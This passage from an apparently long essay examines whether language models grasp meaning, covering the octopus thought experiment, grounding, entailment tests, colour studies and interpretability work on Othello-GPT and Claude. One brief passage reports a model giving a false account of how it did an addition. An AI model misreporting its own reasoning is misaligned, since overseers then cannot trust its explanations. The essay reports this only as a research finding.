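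A more serious problem is that raters reward answers that *seem* true to them. If every rater believed that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, training would favour the false answer, and it isn't clear why the model's function would then be to tell the truth rather than to agree with the raters. In evolution, by contrast, an animal that fails to notice a predator may die whatever anyone believes. Automatically checked rewards come closer to this, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of any rater's opinion. But such rewards mostly concern code and mathematics, so they do little to ground the word "hamburger".

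Coelho Mollo and Millière are also modest about what grounding achieves. Under the blog post, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak compared language models with simple automatic controllers, which engineers also tune until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A defender of the account could accept that a thermostat's metal strip represents temperature in this undemanding sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding gains us if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least answer the charge that all the meaning is in the reader's mind, which is all Coelho Mollo and Millière claim for it. Cojocariu (2026) disputes even this in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, which agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

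### Pictures, tools and robots

Bender and Koller always allowed that data other than text could help. In her May 2026 blog post, Bender conceded that models trained on images and text arguably do understand by the 2020 definition, though only in "an extremely thin way". She thinks little follows from this, and the definition gives a reason to agree with her, because it requires a system to recover what a speaker wants to convey. A model that matches "coconut" to pictures of coconuts has connected the word to something outside language. But when A mentioned coconuts, she wanted B's opinion of her catapult, and labelled pictures of coconuts would not reveal that intention.

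The concession still changes the dispute, because the argument from form was supposed to show that a language model has no access to meaning at all. A critic who grants that a model has some access has to argue about how much more it needs in order to understand, and an argument about degree can't rule out improvement in advance.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think images matter less than this suggests. A model could learn patterns among pixels, as another model learns patterns among words, without representing anything beyond the pixels. They make the same argument about giving a model a body. If engineers attach a language model to a robot so that it translates "fetch the cup" into commands for a separate controller, the model's word "cup" gains no meaning merely because the robot can move.

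Training on action differs from training on captions if success and failure shape the model's internal states. A caption passes on someone's description of a picture, including any mistakes, but a robot that reaches for a cup and misses has failed regardless of what anyone has written about cups. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, and the robot's posture and movements together. They think some internal states in these systems persist because those states help produce particular results in the world. This is most plausible when the robot's own attempts affect its training. A robot that only copied recorded movements would be closer to the imaginary network trained on implants.

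Harnad's test is whether a system can recognize and manipulate what a word refers to. Most AI agents act on computers rather than physical objects. An agent can find a file, open it, rename it and detect that someone has deleted it, so it may have a better claim to mean something by "file" than by "apple". Harnad would probably object that files are themselves made of symbols, since he asks for a direct analog connection to things. But Bender and Koller count computer files among the things outside language that people talk about, so they can't easily dismiss this case.

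Tools also weaken one of Bender and Koller's reasons for thinking that the octopus would fail. The octopus had only old messages, while the islander A's situation kept changing. An agent that looks up a timetable gets information about today's trains that was not in its training data. Looking something up doesn't by itself give the agent's internal states a new function, but training the agent to complete such tasks may. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether that function would belong to the language model, which is one component of the agent, or to the whole loop of model and tools, and they leave the question open.

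Searle would not be persuaded by any of this, because he regards a file listing and a signal from a robot's hand as more symbols for the man to process. Fodor's 1980 objection to that answer still applies.

### Whether post-training supplies communicative intent

In Bender and Koller's account, communicative intent enters twice. A listener has to recover the speaker's intent, and a speaker has to have one.

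Post-training plausibly helps with the first. When people write instructions and then rate the responses, their ratings are evidence of what the instructions were meant to achieve. Suppose a user tells a home assistant "It's cold in here", and raters prefer a response that offers to turn up the heating to one that only agrees that it is cold. The training data now connect an expression with something its speaker wanted, which Bender and Koller said text alone could not do. The evidence is indirect, because a rater may misjudge what the user wanted, but human listeners also have to guess what a speaker wants.

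*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models have no intentions, and that their outputs therefore have no meaning. Many expressions have several possible interpretations, and according to the paper only the speaker's intention can determine which one is meant. The paper also uses Kripke against Mandelkern and Linzen. Kripke held that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do, so the history of the name "Peano" can't make it refer to Peano when the speaker has no intentions.

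Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this requirement and asked how demanding it could be. It can't require speakers to think about their linguistic community, because small children use names successfully without doing so. At most it requires an implicit intention to follow others' use of the word, which Luke has and ants lack. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have this intention, but warn against setting them a higher standard than we set for children.

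In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that a speaker who asserts something makes a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker responsible for. When a language model gives a false answer, only the people who built, deployed or relied on the model can answer for the error. He concludes that the norms of correctness lie entirely on the human side, and that better performance could not change this because having a place in a social practice is not an ability.

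Fenoglio is right that nobody can penalize a language model as they would a dishonest colleague. But communicative intent doesn't seem to require responsibility. A toddler who says "juice" is trying to get something she wants, long before anyone holds her responsible for what she asserts.

A better test case is an agent booking a journey that finds the 9:15 train is cancelled and writes to ask the user whether the 10:15 would do. It waits for the answer, then books the later train if the user agrees and looks for another route if not. If the user seems to have misread the message, it explains again. The message is meant to get a decision that the agent needs in order to continue, and text prediction alone does not supply that purpose. On interpretationism, this may be enough for a simple communicative intent. Someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness will say that the agent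 only behaves as if it had such an intent.

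## How much meaning can be recovered from text alone

An agent that asks its user about a later train has had much more to learn from than the octopus, which had only other people's messages. Bender and Koller thought it hopeless to reconstruct what people mean from messages alone. Other researchers have since used arguments, mathematical proofs, and studies of models trained on text to try to work out how much a learner in the octopus's position could recover.

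### Inferring what the messages leave out

Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* accepts that meanings do not appear in the octopus's data but questions whether this makes them impossible to learn, because statisticians often infer things that never appear in their data. Suppose a shop's ledger gives the daily sales of one item, identified only by a code, and sales alternate between high and low every week or so. A statistician could infer that there are two kinds of day and sort most days correctly. If the item is ice cream, she has separated hot days from cold ones without any temperature data. But if she doesn't know whether the code stands for ice cream or soup, she can't tell which group contains the hot days. One outside fact, such as what the item is, would let her label both groups.

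This is an objection to the premise that a system can learn a relation only from data that carry enough information about both sides of it. The ledger never mentions the weather but carries a good deal of information about it. But the statistician has to assume that there are different kinds of day and that each kind tends to persist. Bender and Koller might call these assumptions outside help, as they did when they said a developer would have to equip a learner to interpret unit tests. Michael answers that every learning system has built-in assumptions, and that very general ones might be enough.

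Michael applies the idea to colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of those words mean. It then swims ashore, and A shows it something light, something warm, and so on. The octopus can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it must have learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". In an online discussion he quotes, Bender agreed that a learner with "a toe hold somewhere" could in principle combine it with the structure of language and get a long way, though she didn't want to say that this was easy or that such systems existed.

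Michael also doubts Bender and Koller's interpretation of early tests of language models. When a researcher asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a ___", its first choice was "robin". BERT may have understood "not" and still given this answer, because it had learned to predict likely words rather than make true statements. People sometimes write false sentences such as "pigs fly", so a model could represent the facts and still predict something false. This argument has limits, since a defender of language models could use it to dismiss any wrong answer.

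Bender and Koller made one easily checked prediction. GPT-2 got simple arithmetic problems wrong, and they argued in an appendix that such problems were beyond "any pure LM". Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen soon got correct answers from GPT-3. Guerzhoy's (2024) paper on teaching the dispute to undergraduates, *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also cites later work in which small Transformers learned to add. Bender and Koller could reply, as Searle did about computers, that a machine can add without knowing what its numerals mean, but they would then be abandoning their prediction.

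Guerzhoy compares the octopus to an astronomer. Early astronomers recorded the movements of lights in the sky without knowing what caused them, and tried several wrong theories. Kepler worked largely from observations Tycho Brahe had already collected, so like the octopus, he had to learn from a record he couldn't influence. Countless theories fit any record, but astronomers prefer simpler ones. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest theory of the islands that fits the messages.

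Bender and Koller could fairly reply that Kepler knew his data were about objects in the sky, while the octopus might not suspect that the messages are about anything. His simplest theory could be about messages alone, without islands. Simplicity would favour a theory with islands only if assuming they exist made the messages easier to predict, as it might once A and B had written enough about tides, tools and food. Even then, the theory would describe a coconut as something people climb trees for and crack open, but the octopus could not learn from it what a coconut looks like to someone standing in front of it.

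*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) includes a section by Christopher Potts and five colleagues on whether large models trained on broad data could come to understand language. They thought it far from obvious that such models could, but knew of no definitive reason to think they couldn't. Another group was already looking for such a reason in the form of a mathematical proof.

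### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, start from the unit tests in Bender and Koller's Java example. They define an assertion as a query about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A programmer might assert that 2+2 equals 4, and an English speaker might say "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". Real text contains only some assertions, and some of those are false. To find the most a learner could get from assertions, they imagine one that can ask about any two expressions in any context and always gets the right answer.

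The learner succeeds if it can give every expression an internal label so that a program can use the labels to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. This is always possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property the paper calls strong transparency. Arithmetic with ordinary numerals has this property. The learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, asks whether each has the same value as the expression being labeled, and uses the first match as the label. The search stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "1+3", so they get the same label and the learner can tell that they are equal. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself.

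In most languages, however, an expression's meaning can depend on its context. In a computer program, *x* can be 2 on one line and 6 on another, and in English, "she" can refer to different people. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small programming languages in which the learner must fail. Each language has a secret number *M*, which may be infinite, and an expression that is true in a context numbered *n* exactly when *n* < *M*. The learner has to work out whether this expression always has the same value as "True".

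Suppose the learner tests contexts 1, 10 and 1,000 and finds that the two expressions agree in all three. If *M* is infinite, they agree in every context, but if *M* is 1,001, they disagree in context 1,001, because 1,001 is not less than itself. Testing context 1,001 too would leave the same problem, because *M* could be 1,002. However many contexts the learner tests before choosing a label, the label will be wrong for some language.

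The proof is sound, but it shows less about the octopus than the paper's title might suggest. The learner has to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. If the contexts stopped at a million, it could learn all it needed to know about *M* with about 20 questions, each halving the range. A person who could run the programs and see their output would also be stuck, since no finite number of runs would reveal whether *M* was infinite. Contact with the world would not remove the difficulty, which is to draw a conclusion about infinitely many cases from finitely many. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than their small languages.

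In the successful case, the learner can get every equation right without any idea that "4" is a number of things. If people had used the same numerals for something else that obeyed the same equations, the learner would have received the same answers and assigned the same labels. The paper accepts that an ungrounded system can't understand meaning if understanding requires identifying things in the world, and examines only whether such a system could copy the relations among meanings.

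### What people don't bother to say

Equality is one such relation, and entailment is another. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the reverse. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) argued in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that a perfect predictor of text would contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which.

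Their argument depends on how people talk. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. The paper turns this into a mathematical model of a speaker who is more likely to say a sentence the more it tells the listener, and less likely to say it the longer or more complicated it is. After "I have two cats", such a speaker has as little reason to add "I have a cat" as to say any other sentence twice. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*, and *p*(*x* end) the probability that a text consists of *x* and nothing more. According to the paper, *x* entails *y* exactly when

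$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\ \text{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\ \text{end})}$$

The left side measures how likely the speaker is to add *y* after *x*, compared with stopping. The right side does the same for repeating *y*, which certainly adds nothing. Here are some invented frequencies, for every billion texts:

| How the text begins | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| "I have two cats." (and ends there) | 500 |
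| "I have two cats. I have a cat." | 5 |
| "I have two cats. I have two cats." | 4 |
| "I have a cat." (and ends there) | 2,000 |
| "I have a cat. I have a cat." | 20 |
| "I have a cat. I have two cats." | 60 |

The test uses only the frequencies of strings to check whether "I have two cats" (*x*) entails "I have a cat" (*y*). The left side is 5/500 = 0.01 and the right side is 20/2,000 = 0.01. They are equal, so the test indicates that *x* entails *y*. When the sentences are swapped, the left side is 60/2,000 = 0.03 and the right side is 4/500 = 0.008, so the test indicates no entailment. The two sides differ because "I have two cats" adds information for someone who has heard only that the speaker has a cat.

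Merrill and colleagues estimated that running the test by counting sentences directly would take about 10<sup>10</sup> training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about 10<sup>17</sup> for ten-word sentences. A model could estimate the probabilities of texts it had never seen, but people hardly ever say the same thing twice in a row, so ordinary training does little to make its estimates of *p*(*yy*), the probability of a sentence followed by itself, accurate. The test partly worked in an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible situations. A later erratum weakened the theorem by showing that the equation can also hold for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other, so the test can falsely indicate entailment.

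In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They scored each pair by taking the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus the logarithm of the right, which should be about zero for entailment and usually higher otherwise. On the four general collections of sentence pairs, however, entailed pairs tended to score higher than the others. With the sign reversed, the test identified entailment better than chance, though far from perfectly, and it generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text. For sentences that differed in "and" and "or", the original sign worked better.

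The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's ideal speaker would. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, Wikipedia and reviews for sentences that followed from the five before them, and found that these made up between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of the sentences. By a rough estimate, the figure for a speaker who always avoided redundancy should be at most about 0.005 per cent. Some of the sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer who had complained of a lemon in his beer added that it was not an orange. Others summed up what came before, such as a reviewer's remark, after a long description of watery oysters, that he was fairly disappointed in them.

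So the models' probabilities do carry information about entailment, as the theory predicted, but with the opposite sign. The researchers knew to flip the sign because they had labelled examples. Someone with only the probabilities could have separated the high-scoring pairs from the low-scoring ones but, like the statistician with her unlabelled ledger, couldn't have told which were the entailments. A language model doesn't have to apply this test to use the information, but the result is evidence that text can carry a relation between meanings in a form that is hard to interpret without outside help.

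### Colours and directions

Colour is harder than entailment for a text-only learner, because entailment connects sentences to other sentences, while the relations among colours come from human eyesight. People see orange as closer to red than to green, and someone who has only read about colours can't check this by looking.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared 18 common colour words with the colours people use them for. They used the names that 51 people gave to each of 330 colour samples, and placed the samples in a standard colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look. They put the colour words into simple sentences such as "the skirt is red" and recorded the vectors that BERT and two similar models produced for the colour words.

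In one comparison, researchers checked whether colour words with similar vectors also named colours that look similar. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on the sentences tested. About 62 per cent of comparisons, such as whether red is closer to orange than to green, therefore came out the same way in BERT's vectors as in human colour perception, against 50 per cent by chance. The relation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, which suggests that the correspondence is real, though loose. An older method that gives each word a single fixed vector scored 0.23, and one based on simple counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17. Patterns of which words occur together therefore contain some of the structure of human colour vision, so a language model that has learned only such patterns may still have learned something about colour.

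The other comparison gave better results. The researchers fitted a linear map, a single table of weights, from word vectors to positions in colour space, and tested it on samples they had left out. After they subtracted the score the same method achieved with shuffled colours, the map explained up to 76 per cent of the variation for BERT, and between 70 and 72 per cent for the simpler methods. But they needed matched words and colours to fit the map, and most of the test samples had names already used in the fitting, so the test involved familiar words more often than new ones.

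Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, showed language models what "left" meant with a few examples in a small grid world written out as text, then asked about related words, such as "right", that the examples had not covered. They did the same with colours. The smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, learned the words in the examples and also handled several it had not been shown. Patel and Pavlick suggest that text alone may teach a model enough about how concepts fit together that it can learn a lot from a little grounding, as Michael had predicted for the octopus.

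The grid was text, so Bender and Koller could say that the model had only connected some forms with other forms. But the result is still some evidence that a text-only learner has something for grounding to build on. If GPT-3 had learned nothing about how "left" relates to "right", an example of one should not have helped with the other.

Some comparisons with people are less favorable. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, a forum post, discusses a 2023 paper in which Siddharth Suresh and colleagues compared how people and language models organize tools, reptiles and amphibians. They concluded that conceptual structure "coheres in human cognition but not in large language models". The models in all these studies are old by the standards of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The scores are still useful evidence about what text contains, since a newer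 model trained on text can't recover a structure that isn't there.

### Do models of words and models of pictures converge?

If text and photographs both reflect the structure of the world, a network trained on text might arrange its vectors much like a network trained on photographs. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo 2022) found that one linear map was enough to pass an image model's output to a language model, which could then respond to pictures without any change to its own weights.

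In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. The researchers took captioned pictures, found each picture's nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and checked how many of those neighbours' captions were also nearest to the picture's own caption according to a language model. The overlap was generally greater for better language models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

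In a 2025 study, Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried to match images to words without captions or other links, using only the distances among the images and the distances among the words. This worked for many small sets of categories. Counting jumping dogs, as in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, is much harder than matching a few categories, but Bender and Koller thought it impossible because nothing linked the words to the pictures. Similar structure among the words and among the pictures can provide a link.

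In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued that this convergence may be overstated, because common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing more in common. After correcting for this, they found that vision and language models still tended to agree about which things were close neighbours, but most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement disappeared. The remaining agreement would be enough for a network to place dogs near wolves, but not to work out how everything in the world is related.

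### Relations among meanings and what they are about

These results all concern how meanings relate to one another, and none shows that a text-only system can tell what the expressions refer to. The learner labelled "2+2" and "1+3" alike without identifying them as numbers, and the colour vectors had the right neighbours but nothing that marked them as colours. A structure fits any set of things related in the same way, so a vector for red could equally well stand for a town.

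However, the missing part may be small. Suppose the octopus comes ashore and sees 18 colours, and has to match them with 18 words he knows. If he had learned nothing about how the words were related, there would be 18! possible matchings, about 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, and he would need at least 53 yes-or-no answers to find the right one. Suppose instead that he has already placed the words on three scales, and can place the colours he sees on three scales of his own. He only has to work out which scale is which and which way round each one goes. That leaves

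$$3!\times 2^3=48$$

possibilities, so six answers would do. This assumes that his scales are accurate and that he knows these words go with what he sees rather than with what he tastes. But most of the work would have happened underwater.

Different parts of Bender and Koller's argument depend on different halves of this distinction. Their claim that the octopus could not pick out a coconut concerns knowing what the word refers to. None of the formal or experimental results refutes this claim, because the learner always had either a few matched examples or data from outside the text.

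The claim that the octopus would give himself away in conversation is different, because his replies are only more text and he never has to point at anything. To advise A about her catapult, he has to know how ropes, weight and distance are related, and to work out from her message what she has built. The Java test is similar, because a program's inputs and outputs can also be written as strings. A model could learn to predict what a program prints without connecting any symbol to a physical object. If text carries enough information about these relations, there is no general reason the octopus must fail, although he might still fail from lack of data or a poor learning method.

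A speaker's intent can be partly recovered from text. Entailment mostly concerns the standing meaning of sentences, but text also contains evidence of what speakers intend, because replies often show how people took a remark. If "It's cold in here" is often followed by "I'll shut the window", a learner could work out that the remark often serves as a request, though it would still have only other words from which to learn what a window is.

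Bender and Koller can therefore keep their conclusion that text alone does not give meaning, if meaning is a relation between words and things outside language. But they can't use that conclusion to predict that a text-only system will talk nonsense about coconuts. They also can't say that such a system has learned nothing about meaning, unless learning how meanings relate to one another doesn't count. Anyone who thinks that a word can refer through its history of human use will dispute even the conclusion they can keep, since on that view the octopus's "coconut" may refer to coconuts even if he has never seen one.

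## What has been found inside language models

Text contains a good deal of information about how meanings are related, but a model trained on it may not have learned much of that. The octopus, for example, might work out the layout of the islands from the messages or get by on stock phrases. Researchers can investigate what a language model has learned because they can record every number it computes.

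The numbers are hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann use a distinction from David Marr, who thought that a full account of an information-processing system should cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers set a language model's problem, which is to predict tokens, and they know how the chips work. But the procedure emerged in training instead of being written by engineers, and its details are spread across billions of parameters.

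### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read a fact off a model's vectors. Suppose they want to know whether a model keeps track of whether the customer in a story has paid. They label thousands of stories "paid" or "not paid", run them through the model and save the vector *x* that one layer produces for each story. The simplest kind of probe looks for a list of weights *w* and a number *b* such that

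$$w\cdot x+b$$

is positive for the "paid" stories and negative for the others. If the probe also classifies new stories correctly, the vectors contain information about payment, in a form that a single weighted sum can extract. Researchers call this a linear probe. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead of the weighted sum, so it can find information in more complicated forms.

A successful probe proves little by itself, because the probe may have computed the information instead of finding it in the model's vectors. A list of the moves in a board game determines the position on the board, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the position from a network that had only stored the moves. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a network with random weights and check how much worse it does. Even if the model computed the information, it may not use it. For example,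 its vectors could contain a record of payment that has no effect on any later layer.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change the vectors partway through the calculation so that the probe reads "not paid" instead of "paid", then let the model finish. If the model uses the information, its answer should now fit a customer who left without paying. The prediction has to be this specific because almost any damage to a network changes its output somehow.

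### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on a network that played the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so knowing who placed a disc doesn't tell you whose it is now.

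The network, Othello-GPT, was a small Transformer with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are filled at the start. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of tokens, with no rules and no picture of a board. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

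Linear probes for the colour of each square had error rates above 20 per cent. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, against about 26 per cent on a network with random weights, so the low error rate depended on the network's training. The researchers then picked a square, adjusted the vectors until the probe gave a different reading for it, and compared the network's top choices with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 altered positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the altered position, so the network can't have been recalling games that contained it, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

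*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells an analogy of Li's. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many games it starts calling out legal moves. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

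The failure of the linear probes left room for doubt. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, someone who knows enough meteorology could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed much of this doubt by using linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The probes then got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Interventions also became simpler, since adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's representation of the board. The network's moves then fitted the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors.

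Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right list of moves at an earlier layer than it had the whole board, so the board representation did not fully explain its predictions. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut that doesn't require the whole board. But changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in late games, which suggests that the network used both the board and the shortcut.

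Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other designs in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on Othello games and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The models had also learned very similar features of the board.

### Programs with hidden steps

Othello-GPT's training data contained only moves. In a study published in 2024, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT trained a Transformer on data closer to Bender and Koller's Java example: small programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by a few examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The data never showed the robot's positions in between, but as training went on, a probe could extract those positions from the model's vectors with increasing accuracy.

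Jin and Rinard also checked whether the probe was interpreting the programs itself. They changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes to read off the positions that the programs would produce under the new meanings. If the probes were doing all the interpreting, they should have done equally well with either set of meanings. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model's vectors already reflected the original meanings.

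Bender and Koller thought that a learner could use such pairs of inputs and outputs only if a developer had equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's model wasn't equipped this way and was trained only to predict the next token. The experiment is therefore good evidence against that requirement. It doesn't refute the claim about learning from code alone, because the model had inputs and outputs to learn from.

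### Rhymes, translations and sums in a commercial model

An Othello network is much simpler than a chat system. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the smaller of the models sold by their employer, Anthropic. A single number in such a model usually plays a part in many unrelated tasks, so they built an approximate copy with 30 million "features", each tending to be active for one recognizable topic or task. They traced how these features affected one another, then tested their explanation by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

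One language model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut that went from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

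To study rhyme, the researchers gave the model a first line that ended with "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended with "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed words earlier in the line as well as the last one. In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for a word they had chosen, and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended with that word. Although the model produces one token at a time, guessing the rhyme early helps it predict the words that lead up to the rhyme, because the people who wrote the training poems often chose their rhymes in advance.

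The model also shared features between languages. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual were active in all three cases. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. A pattern that only recorded which English words appear near "small" could not do this, since the French and Chinese prompts contain no English words. English was still the default in some ways, as the shared features had stronger direct links to English answers.

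The model added 36 and 59 in a way that was not much like the method children learn at school. One route through the model estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used a memorized fact to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in unexpected places, such as when the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995.

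When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They had found it using a different method. The explanation probably came from the many explanations of arithmetic in its training data, so the parrot metaphor is apt on this point. But the model got the sum right through a calculation that the explanation didn't mention. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what happened inside it. The false explanation doesn't show that the model can't add, since people also misdescribe how they reach their answers.

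Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's workings. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. Their examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist but do not show that they are typical.

### Words a model could say but doesn't

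In July 2026 another group at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looked for a more general pattern. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a vector inclines the model to say, either next or later on. If *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* is the vector at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, and *h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position *t*′, the lens uses the average

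$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over many positions in 1,000 texts. The fraction measures how much a small change in the earlier vector affects the final one. Averaging over so many texts removes effects that depend on one particular context. The researchers multiply a vector by *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a ranked list of words.

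In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, words such as "halfway" and "done" appeared near the top of the lens's list, although neither was in the prompt or the output. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's biological function from its sequence. When the researchers suppressed this whole set of representations, the model still wrote fluently and could parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

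The suppression result is better evidence than the lists, because the lens can only describe a vector in words and would have produced words whatever the vector's role. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Suppressing these representations damaged reasoning but left fluent text largely intact, which shouldn't have happened if they were merely a side effect. This bears on the parrot metaphor too, because it suggests that producing fluent text and working something out depend partly on different things inside the model.

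### Good directions from a bad map

Other experiments have found much less order. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and four colleagues trained Transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. The models almost always gave legal turns, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection. By the standards of the first Othello experiment, this was evidence of an internal map.

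The researchers then tested whether the map was coherent. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same turns from there, and routes that end at different intersections should eventually allow different ones. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street plan from the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that passed over others at impossible angles. The errors also affected how well the models handled detours. When about 1 per cent of turns were detours, one model's share of valid journeys fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds.

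People also give good directions from distorted mental maps, so the invented streets don't by themselves show that a model has no map. The trouble with detours is stronger evidence against a map, because one of the main uses of a map is finding a way around a closed road. Models trained on random journeys had more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones, perhaps because random journeys pass through more unusual places. The same study found a coherent board in an Othello network trained on random games, but not in one trained on championship games.

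In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a Transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions very accurately. According to Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> at a distance *r* is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *G* is a constant. If the model had predicted the orbits by using something like this law, a little further training should have taught it to state the forces. Instead, the forces it gave followed a formula that made no physical sense, and the formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. In the comparison between the octopus and an astronomer, this model had become a good observer of orbits without finding the reason for them.

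The researchers tried a similar test with Othello. After a little further training to report the board, a network often reported a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Information about the real board can be present in the vectors without being what the network most readily uses for a new task. Probes can read the board almost perfectly, but Nanda and colleagues' probes needed about 100,000 training examples. Training to predict legal moves rewards a network for distinguishing two positions only when the difference affects which moves are legal, then or later in the game.

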